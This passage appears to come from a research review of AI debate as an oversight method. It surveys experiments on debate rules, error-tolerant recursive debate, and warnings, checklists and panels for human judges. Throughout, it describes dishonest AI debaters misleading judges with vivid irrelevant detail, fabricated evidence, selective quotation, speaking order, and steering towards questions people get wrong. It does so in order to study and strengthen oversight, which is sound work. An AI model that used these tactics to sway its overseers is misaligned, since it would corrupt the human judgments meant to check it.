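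The subject matter also limits the comparison. A judge of mathematics can often check a step itself, as when checking the algebra exposed the critic's bluff, but a judge who cannot read the engineers' report cannot do this. Mathematics problems also give debaters little room for vivid, irrelevant detail such as a description of a brass band. The solver's invented praise shows that training can produce irrelevant material that nobody requested, but these experiments did not test whether debaters would learn to use vivid detail on a subject with more room for it.

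## Debate rules that limit the effect of presentation

A word limit on critiques stopped one of Kenton and colleagues' critics from taking over. Developers can also decide what debaters may show, when they speak and whether they can object to a point. Each rule limits some kinds of influence but not others, and most also make it harder for an honest debater to explain the truth. Few researchers have compared debates with and without a particular rule, so much of the evidence is indirect.

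### Quotations that software has checked

In the New York study, software highlighted in yellow any words a debater had copied exactly from the story. This rule prevents fabrication, so it would expose the invented memo in the bridge debate. But the debater for rust could still quote the sentence about rusty cables and leave out the next one. A genuine sentence about the brass band would also get the same highlighting as the decisive evidence.

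Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies between February and August 2023. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from the debate team and six members of the research team.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
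| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

The difference between the two human formats was significant (p = .04), although the researchers introduced consultancy only in June and the group of debaters changed during the study. All four formats used checked quotations, so the ten-point gap measures the effect of having an opponent, not of checking quotations.

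Checking quotations wasn't enough to prevent deception when the judge heard from only one side. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, yet those who argued for the wrong answer still deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent could have quoted it.

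Michael and colleagues also classified the judges' mistakes, about 25 in each human format. They blamed rhetoric and style for only 8% of the mistaken debates (about two). Far more often, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater (38%) or the honest debater failed to use important evidence (46%). This suggests that presentation was a minor problem, but the researchers could count only the effects they could detect. If a judge had believed a sentence because it was easy to read, the researchers would not have learned this from the judge or the transcript.

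The main drawback of the rule is that it needs a source that both sides accept. A story or an engineers' report meets this requirement, but many scientific questions have no such text.

### Plain text and equal space

Banning pictures would remove the photograph of the bridge's opening day. Software could also strip bold type and capitals, which the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiments used against a weakened AI judge. This takes little effort, but none of the debate experiments tested how much it helps human judges.

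A ban on pictures doesn't stop debaters from using vivid writing. In Newman and colleagues' experiment, short descriptions of photographs increased belief about as much as the photographs did, and Liu and colleagues swayed judges with debates that were entirely in text. The ban also excludes pictures that are real evidence, such as a photograph of a crack in the pier.

Equal length limits address judges' tendency to trust longer text. In the detective experiment, longer speeches seemed to win more verdicts, though they also contained an extra reason. With a limit, decorative detail also leaves less room for argument. For example, 150 characters about the brass band would use up a fifth of a 750-character speech.

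A space limit also restricts the opponent. One debater can quote the sentence about rusty cables in a few words, but the opponent has to quote the next sentence and explain why it matters. Equal space therefore favours the side with the simpler story, which may be the false one.

### Simultaneous turns in both orders

In a sequential debate, the second speaker can answer the first speaker's latest speech and gets the last word. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested how much speaking second matters. Four language models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity, and a weaker model judged them. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates and took turns to speak second. If order made no difference, the second speaker should have won about 145 of them, but in five of the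 six pairings the second speaker won significantly more.

Because each model spoke second equally often, differences in skill cannot explain the second speaker's advantage. But the judge was an AI system, and because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment cannot show whether speaking order made verdicts less accurate. People in the detective experiment seemed to favour the first speaker, though the effect of speaking order could not be separated from differences between the stories. Which speaker benefits may depend on the judge, so designers cannot rely on a fixed handicap to correct for speaking order.

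The researchers can instead have both debaters write each round without seeing the other's current speech. Neither speech in a round then answers the other, so the researchers can show the same debate to judges in either order. In a sequential debate, reversing the speeches would put the reply before the argument. If two equally good cases would split the verdicts 61 to 39 in favour of the first speaker, as the model fitted to the detective debates implies, each case would win half the time across both orders. Individual judges are as biased as before, but training no longer rewards a debater for speaking first. Judging both orders takes twice as many verdicts.

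Simultaneous turns also leave both closing speeches unanswered, so each side can save a misleading point for the end. Liu and colleagues did not allow new evidence in the final speeches, which would limit this tactic.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) later combined simultaneous turns, both orders and a 100-word limit in debates about little-known science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, but did not improve with consultancy. The researchers did not vary the rules one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

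The New York study also kept judges from using writing time as a clue. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so judges saw neither side's speech until both were ready.

### Objecting that a point is irrelevant

The debater for the damaged pier could point out in one sentence that the brass band would have played no matter which part of the bridge later failed. A judge can check that without knowing anything about bridges. None of the debate experiments tested this kind of objection, so the best evidence on how well such objections work comes from AI judges.

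In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debates about programs and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer and defended it, and a critic then chose whether to agree or disagree. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The comparison condition, open consultancy, had no critic. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic's job was to help check the answer rather than reveal hidden evidence.

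The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how much the critic added and how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
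| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two, judges checked much less once a critic was present, and they treated the criticism as testimony and summarised it. Those critics were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reduced checking from the effect of the critics' limited ability. The experiment covered only five pairings, and the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers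 simplified the judge's instructions.

Elasky and colleagues give an example of each outcome. The task in one programming problem was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposed program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the total for three nodes must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

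In the failed example, the critic correctly said that a program broke when *n* was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special case for zero that the program did not contain. The judge then rejected the objection with high confidence.

A debater who objects that evidence is irrelevant should give the judge a reason the judge can test. For example, the judge can test "the band would have played either way" but has to take "my opponent is trying to distract you" on trust. Even with a testable objection, the judge may find the more vivid case easier to believe.

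One critique provided almost all of the benefit. When the researchers removed the later speeches, judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. A single critique suits problems that one counterexample can settle, but the result may not hold for people weighing stories. In the New York study, a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong ended after one round, before either side could answer the other. Another 8% ended as soon as the judge changed sides. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both cases.

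Replies may also matter more in training than in a single verdict. Kenton and colleagues found that a solver's reply helped their weakened judge stay reliable over many updates. Elasky and colleagues say their results do not cover training.

Debaters could abuse a right to object, because a debater rewarded for winning has a reason to call every strong point irrelevant. Designers could limit the number of objections. They could also let a separate person or model rule on objections before the judge reads the speech, much as courts can exclude evidence before a jury sees it. The judge would then not have to ignore material they had already read, but whoever made the rulings would have a great deal of power over the outcome.

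### Pictures that both sides can examine

A ban on pictures makes no sense when the debate is about a picture. If the question is whether a photograph shows a cracked pier, both debaters should have the whole photograph. Software can confirm that any detail they show comes from it, just as it can check a quotation against its source. If a detail is misleading, the opponent can respond by showing the area around it.

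*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) describes a game in which players reveal squares of a picture to a frozen judge. Having an opponent largely stopped players from misleading the judge through their choice of which genuine squares to reveal. This supports letting the opponent choose from the same picture. But the judge was a program and every square was part of the picture being judged, so the experiment did not test how people respond to vivid but irrelevant evidence.

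Other work on images is less direct. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2024 study that included questions about images. In that study, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than in studies with hidden texts. Liu and colleagues cite work by Lakara and colleagues on detecting visual misinformation, which suggests debate helps AI systems more when they can also retrieve evidence and cross-check it.

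Designers can test whether a picture affects verdicts by removing it. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers blanked out or swapped images and measured how often AI judges changed their verdicts. In a debate, half the judges could see the photograph of opening day along with the speeches, and the other half could see only the speeches. Any difference in their verdicts would be the effect of the photograph, which proves nothing. If verdicts about the cracked pier did not change when someone swapped the photograph, the judges might have ignored it or failed to see the difference.

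### Arguments that survive human error

Every rule so far is meant to keep debaters from causing judges to make mistakes. Theorists have also asked whether a debate could reach the right answer even if its judges make some mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as one condition for training AI systems safely through debate. In 2025, Irving proposed a way to weaken this condition.

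*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, uses recursive debate, in which the debaters break a hard problem into simpler ones until the questions are simple enough for a person to answer. The paper suggests that this could let people judge more complex problems accurately.

Let H(x) be the answer a person gives to question x. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody needs to know which ones:

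Pr(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ,

where μ describes how likely each question is to come up. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may pick a set of questions and replace the human's answers to them with anything he likes, as long as the set makes up no more than a fraction ε of μ.

This stops Alice from using human error to win with a false claim. If a photograph leads people to say, wrongly, that the cables had rusted through, Bob can overwrite that answer with the correct one. But he can also overwrite correct answers with wrong ones, so even a true claim wins only if its argument survives the worst changes he can make.

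Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.2%, so Bob can overwrite two answers. Alice correctly argues that the damaged pier closed the bridge.

| Alice's argument | Answers Bob must overwrite to defeat it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps, all of them necessary | 1 | Alice loses |
| Three separate proofs, any one of which is enough | 3 | Alice wins |
| Five pieces of evidence, of which most must favour her | 3 | Alice wins |

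The protocol's protection depends on rejecting claims that have only fragile arguments, even when those claims are true. Many claims may be like this, since a long proof usually fails if any step is wrong.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) puts a price on fragile arguments. Its protocol uses a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which is roughly the number of separate ways to overturn a conclusion by changing some of the answers beneath it. In the table, it is 3 for the chain of three steps, 1 for the three separate proofs and 5/3 for the five pieces of evidence. If Alice's main answer is wrong, one run of the protocol catches her with probability

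ρ^(−d),

where ρ is the sensitivity and d is the number of levels in the argument. With four levels, that is 1 in 81 for a sensitivity of 3, about 13% for 5/3, and certainty for 1. Designers can permit more fragile arguments, but they then need far more computation to check them.

Irving's rule is also hard to apply in practice because Bob cannot list every question he would overwrite. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob near the start and asking it, one question at a time, whether to overwrite the answer. Testing the copy on questions sampled from μ would show whether it overwrites too many answers. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate began.

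### When debaters steer towards people's mistakes

Choosing μ is harder. It could describe the questions people ordinarily face or the ones trained debaters end up asking, and these may be very different.

Suppose people get 1% of ordinary questions wrong. If debaters learn to steer towards those questions until they make up 40% of the questions in debates, the judges will be wrong 40% of the time. People's error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%, but that no longer keeps errors rare in debates. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar worry that, when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

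Using ordinary questions can also make the rule too harsh, because all the questions anyone could ask about one bridge are a tiny fraction of the questions people face. If Bob picks his set after hearing the topic, he could overwrite every answer about the bridge, and Alice could never win.

Developers could instead define μ by the questions that debaters actually ask, which developers can observe. They would then have to show, usually without an answer key, that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly. Larger teams with more time and expertise could check a sample. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until debates stop being useful and then lower it a little, but this finds the most protection that keeps debates useful, which may be less than they need.

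In the photograph experiments, people accepted false claims on hard trivia about half the time even without pictures, so an ε of 1% would be unattainable on such questions. Pictures had little effect on claims that people could judge from their own knowledge. Breaking a problem into questions that people can judge this way might therefore reduce both ordinary mistakes and the influence of pictures, but debaters with weak cases would have a reason to steer the debate toward uncertain questions.

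*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a 2026 theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, argues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk, according to a summary by Carro and colleagues. Recursive debate is especially vulnerable if the debaters narrow one disputed point to a single simple question, because a dishonest debater then needs only one kind of question that people reliably get wrong.

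Asking more people helps only when their errors are not systematic. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of answering correctly, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a vivid description lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

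## Warnings, criteria, training and panels for human judges

A majority vote helps only when most of the voters would have been right on their own, so a panel needs judges who are hard to sway. Psychologists have directly tested whether warnings make people harder to sway with photographs and repetition, but they have much less evidence on checklists and training. Researchers seem to have tried only voting and discussion with human judges of AI debates, so warnings, checklists and training are still only proposals in that setting.

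### Warnings about pictures

A warning could make people doubt everything more, help them tell true claims from false ones, or stop a picture from influencing them. Response bias (c) and sensitivity (d′) help distinguish these outcomes. The invented numbers below start with the judge from the earlier example, who says "true" six percentage points more often when a claim has a picture. In the second row, the judge accepts ten fewer claims in every hundred, whether they are true or false. In the third, the judge accepts five more true claims and five fewer false ones.

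| Effect of the warning | c, no picture | c, with picture | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.13 |
| More doubt about everything | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Better judgment, same pull from pictures | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.38 |
| No pull from pictures | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.13 |

Better judgment would help a debate judge even if pictures still swayed them, because they would be close to undecided less often. Doubting everything more would not help, because the doubt would apply equally to both answers.

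*Truthiness*, by Newman and Zhang, describes an experiment by Ly and Newman in which some participants read the warning "take your time and think critically before responding to each claim". They became better at telling true claims from false ones, but photographs still made them more likely to judge claims true. Telling people that the photographs only illustrated the claims, and were not evidence for them, did not remove this effect either. Only telling them to ignore the photographs did.

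Some of these warnings may have weakened the effect without anyone noticing. King-Nyberg calculates that reliably telling an effect of 0.25 standard deviations from one of 0.20 would take thousands of people per group, so a warning that removed a fifth of the effect would look useless in an experiment of ordinary size.

An instruction to ignore photographs may work where an explanation fails, because people do not know how photographs influence them. After one experiment on commodity prices, 62% of participants said the photographs had helped them understand or imagine the claims, and only 10% said the photographs had made the claims more credible.

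Telling judges to ignore pictures is of limited use in a debate, because the designers could remove any picture that judges can safely ignore. The lines about the brass band are harder to ignore because they are part of a speech, and the judge has to read them to find out that they are irrelevant.

Doubts expressed by other people can also lower belief in a claim. Spearing, Garib Jankauskas and colleagues (2026), in *You sure about that?*, showed 200 people in the UK 48 claims formatted as social media posts. A sceptical comment lowered belief by 0.12 standard deviations, a picture of a sceptical face by 0.07, and a flat denial such as "There's no record of this" by 0.23. None of the comments gave any evidence.

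Spearing and colleagues combined true and false claims in these averages, so the result shows that people were more sceptical, not that they judged the claims better. Because 32 of the 48 claims were false, people who doubted every claim would have seemed more accurate.

### Warnings about repetition

The timing of a warning about repetition seems to matter. Nieman Lab describes research by Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz in which telling people that some claims were false weakened the repetition effect but did not remove it. The warning worked only if it came before people first saw the claims. Debate judges have something like this warning from the start, since they know the two sides cannot both be right.

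The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues does not confirm that warnings help. Repetition raised belief by 0.34 standard deviations in studies that warned people before the first reading and by 0.44 in studies that did not. For warnings given just before people judged the claims, the figures were 0.38 with a warning and 0.37 without. Neither difference was reliable. But the studies also differed in many other ways, whereas Jalbert and colleagues tested the warning itself. Paying people to be accurate does not remove the repetition effect either.

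Having people judge truth at the first reading works better than warning them, and nearly removes the illusory-truth effect. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports the same pattern whether people had seen a lot of advertising or a little. It also describes an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, who told participants that every claim in the first part of the study was false. Participants then treated ease of reading as a sign of falsehood. A debate judge who learned to distrust fluent writing would have the opposite bias and be no better at finding the right answer.

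Warnings may also be too weak once a judge has seen a debater's false evidence. People often keep relying on information after someone corrects it, even when they remember the correction. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), a detailed warning about this tendency reduced but did not eliminate it.

### Criteria and checklists

Legal scholars have suggested similar aids for professional judges. In *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave trial judges in Florida a three-question cognitive reflection test, and on average the judges got fewer than half of the questions right. The researchers recommended giving judges more time, having them write out their reasons more often, and using checklists. The test did not measure whether these aids work. The scores are also weak evidence of how pictures would affect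 judges, since images influenced Gagliardi and colleagues' students more when the students did well on such a test.

A checklist for AI debate could apply the likelihood ratio by having the judge ask about each piece of evidence, "Would I expect to see this if the other answer were right?" For the brass band the answer is yes, so the judge should give it no weight. Inspectors might find some rust even on an old bridge that closed because of flood damage, so the judge should ask what the rest of the report says.

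Nobody seems to have tested such a checklist on debate judges. In the photograph experiments, people were swayed by photographs even when they knew the photographs were not evidence, so a judge could likewise answer the question correctly and still find the vivid side more believable. A stricter procedure would have the judge list the evidence that passed the test, and a second person decide from that list alone. A general preference for one kind of evidence is not enough, since the detective judges who relied on physical evidence were swayed as often as the others.

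The wording of the question might matter too. A related photograph made people more likely to believe that a wine had received a high rating, but had no effect, or the opposite effect, on whether they believed it had received a low one. Newman and Zhang suggest that ease of processing feels pleasant, and so supports favourable judgments more than unfavourable ones. If so, asking judges which answer has the more serious flaw might give pictures less influence than asking which answer is right. This is only a guess, because photographs also made people more willing to believe that celebrities were dead.

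### Time, feedback and expertise

The evidence that giving judges more time would help is weak. In King-Nyberg's data, photographs influenced slow answers less than quick ones, but participants chose their own pace. Ye and colleagues found that repetition had an effect of 0.42 standard deviations when people had up to five seconds to judge each claim and 0.27 when they had a longer fixed time. That difference could easily be due to chance.

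Extra time at the first reading may strengthen the effect of repetition. The effect was larger when people first saw each claim for more than five seconds, though this result weakened under different assumptions about missing data. Extra time probably helps most when the judge has something to check, such as a quotation or a step in a calculation.

Feedback has a clearer benefit, but it needs questions with known answers. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people learned to discount an unreliable assistant only when someone told them the right answers. An AI judge trained on the picture-revealing game also became harder to mislead. Before people judge real debates, developers could let them practise on debates with known answers, including some with irrelevant decoration. No one has tested whether this training would carry over to other subjects or to tricks the judges had never seen.

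Knowing the subject protects people from being swayed by pictures better than any personal trait researchers have tested. Newman and Zhang found no reliable evidence that people who enjoy thinking hard are swayed less. In a study at a science centre, the effect of pictures did not differ reliably between age groups, from age three to 60. But knowledge only reduces the effect, and debate judges often lack it.

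Direct experience may not remove the effect either. In one experiment, people tasted wines with names such as "Two Quills". They were still more likely to believe that a wine had a high rating if they saw a picture related to its name, such as quills in a pot of ink.

Pictures can also make people overestimate what they know. In experiments by Cardwell and colleagues, participants said they knew more about how watches work when they saw a photograph of a watch face, but their explanations were no better. This could be a problem for any procedure that gives more weight to confident judges.

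### How people changed their minds after a debate

In experiments published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested several procedures for judging debates between AI systems. They recruited about 690 people online and analysed data from 507. The questions came from ten areas of science and technology that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers kept the numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal. Each person then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded exploratory research and then gave up. They answered again after a debate between two copies of Claude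 Opus 4.5 or a consultancy with one copy, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 both times.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 80 | 92 |
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 57 → 73 | 58 → 68 |

The improvement after debate was significant after correction for the number of tests (p = .028). But the debate group started ten points lower, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The gap between the groups' final scores is also small enough to be due to chance.

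How judges changed their minds is better evidence for debate. Of the judges who started with the wrong answer, 35% switched after a debate, compared with 11% of those who started with the right one. After consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%. The consultant changed many judges' minds whether or not it argued for the truth, and consultancy raised their confidence more than debate did.

Debate did not fully overcome wrong beliefs. Among people who started with the wrong general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, still below chance. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

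The experiment shows that an opponent can help people correct mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't test whether people can resist irrelevant detail, because none was deliberately added to the debates.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting the existing answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The members of a group never met. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both improvements were significant.

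The debate accounts for most of this improvement. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what happened. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups after the debate from 45 to 47, too small a difference to show that weighting helps.

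Still, confidence was somewhat informative about accuracy. When the researchers kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. In the detective experiment, by contrast, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Weighting verdicts by confidence could backfire in a debate with vivid but irrelevant material, because the judges most swayed by that material might also be the most confident.

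Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Groups of two to four people talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Among people with the wrong general belief, confidence rose from 63 to 68 during the discussion, while accuracy stayed at 48%. Other participants joined a chat with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase may be due to chance.

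Jurors might point out irrelevant material to each other, but these groups had none to point out. Discussion could therefore still help when a debate contains some.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers also built panels of AI judges and instructed each member to start from a right or wrong general belief. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different models, but didn't improve panels of seven copies of one model. Members of the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

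### When judges share a bias

As the example of 101 people showed, a vote does not correct a bias that everyone shares. But some members of a panel may not share it. If each of three independent judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

When *p* is 60%, the majority is right about 65% of the time. Now suppose that decoration on the wrong side lowers a judge's accuracy to 45%. The panel's accuracy depends on how many of its members the decoration sways:

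| Judges swayed | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| One | 58% |
| Two | 50% |
| All three | 43% |

With all three judges swayed, the panel does slightly worse than one swayed judge would do alone.

A bias can harm a panel even if it leaves each judge slightly better than chance. The rhetorical devices in the detective experiment shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. A shift of that size toward the wrong side would lower a single judge's accuracy from 60% to about 51%, and the panel's from 65% to 52%. The panel loses about 13 points because a small change in every judge's accuracy has a larger effect on a close vote. A debater in training could therefore gain more from a trick that works on everyone if a panel decides the reward than if a single judge does.

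Carro and colleagues' human groups show the same limit with mistaken beliefs. Majority votes after the debate were right 83% of the time when most members had started with the right general belief, but 42% of the time when most had started with the wrong one. Individuals who had started with the wrong belief were right about as often as those latter groups.

A panel therefore needs members with different weaknesses, and choosing people of different ages or personalities may not achieve this. Developers could instead give one or two judges a version of the debate without pictures or decorative passages. This too is only a proposal, and someone would have to decide which material was irrelevant before removing it.

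### Experiments that AISI has asked for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, wants researchers to test many of these ideas on people who supervise AI. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, AISI asks whether pooling judgments, weighting them by confidence or letting people discuss them would improve AI training. Weighting could give less influence to a person's less certain answers, or to people whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. Carro and colleagues offer early evidence on all three methods, but they measured the accuracy of verdicts and did not train an AI system on them.

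AISI also asks whether giving judges more time to reflect is worthwhile, since slower judges provide fewer verdicts for training. Ideally, people would decide quickly on very easy and very hard questions, and take longer on those where thinking could change the answer. It is unclear whether they do this when they judge AI systems.

Two other questions on the agenda concern presentation more directly. People often judge human experts by their tone, confidence and crispness, and AISI wants to know whether any similar signals are trustworthy in AI systems. It also asks for experiments on whether small changes to what people read can greatly change the outcome of an oversight method. One such experiment could add the brass band to one side of the bridge debate and change nothing else.
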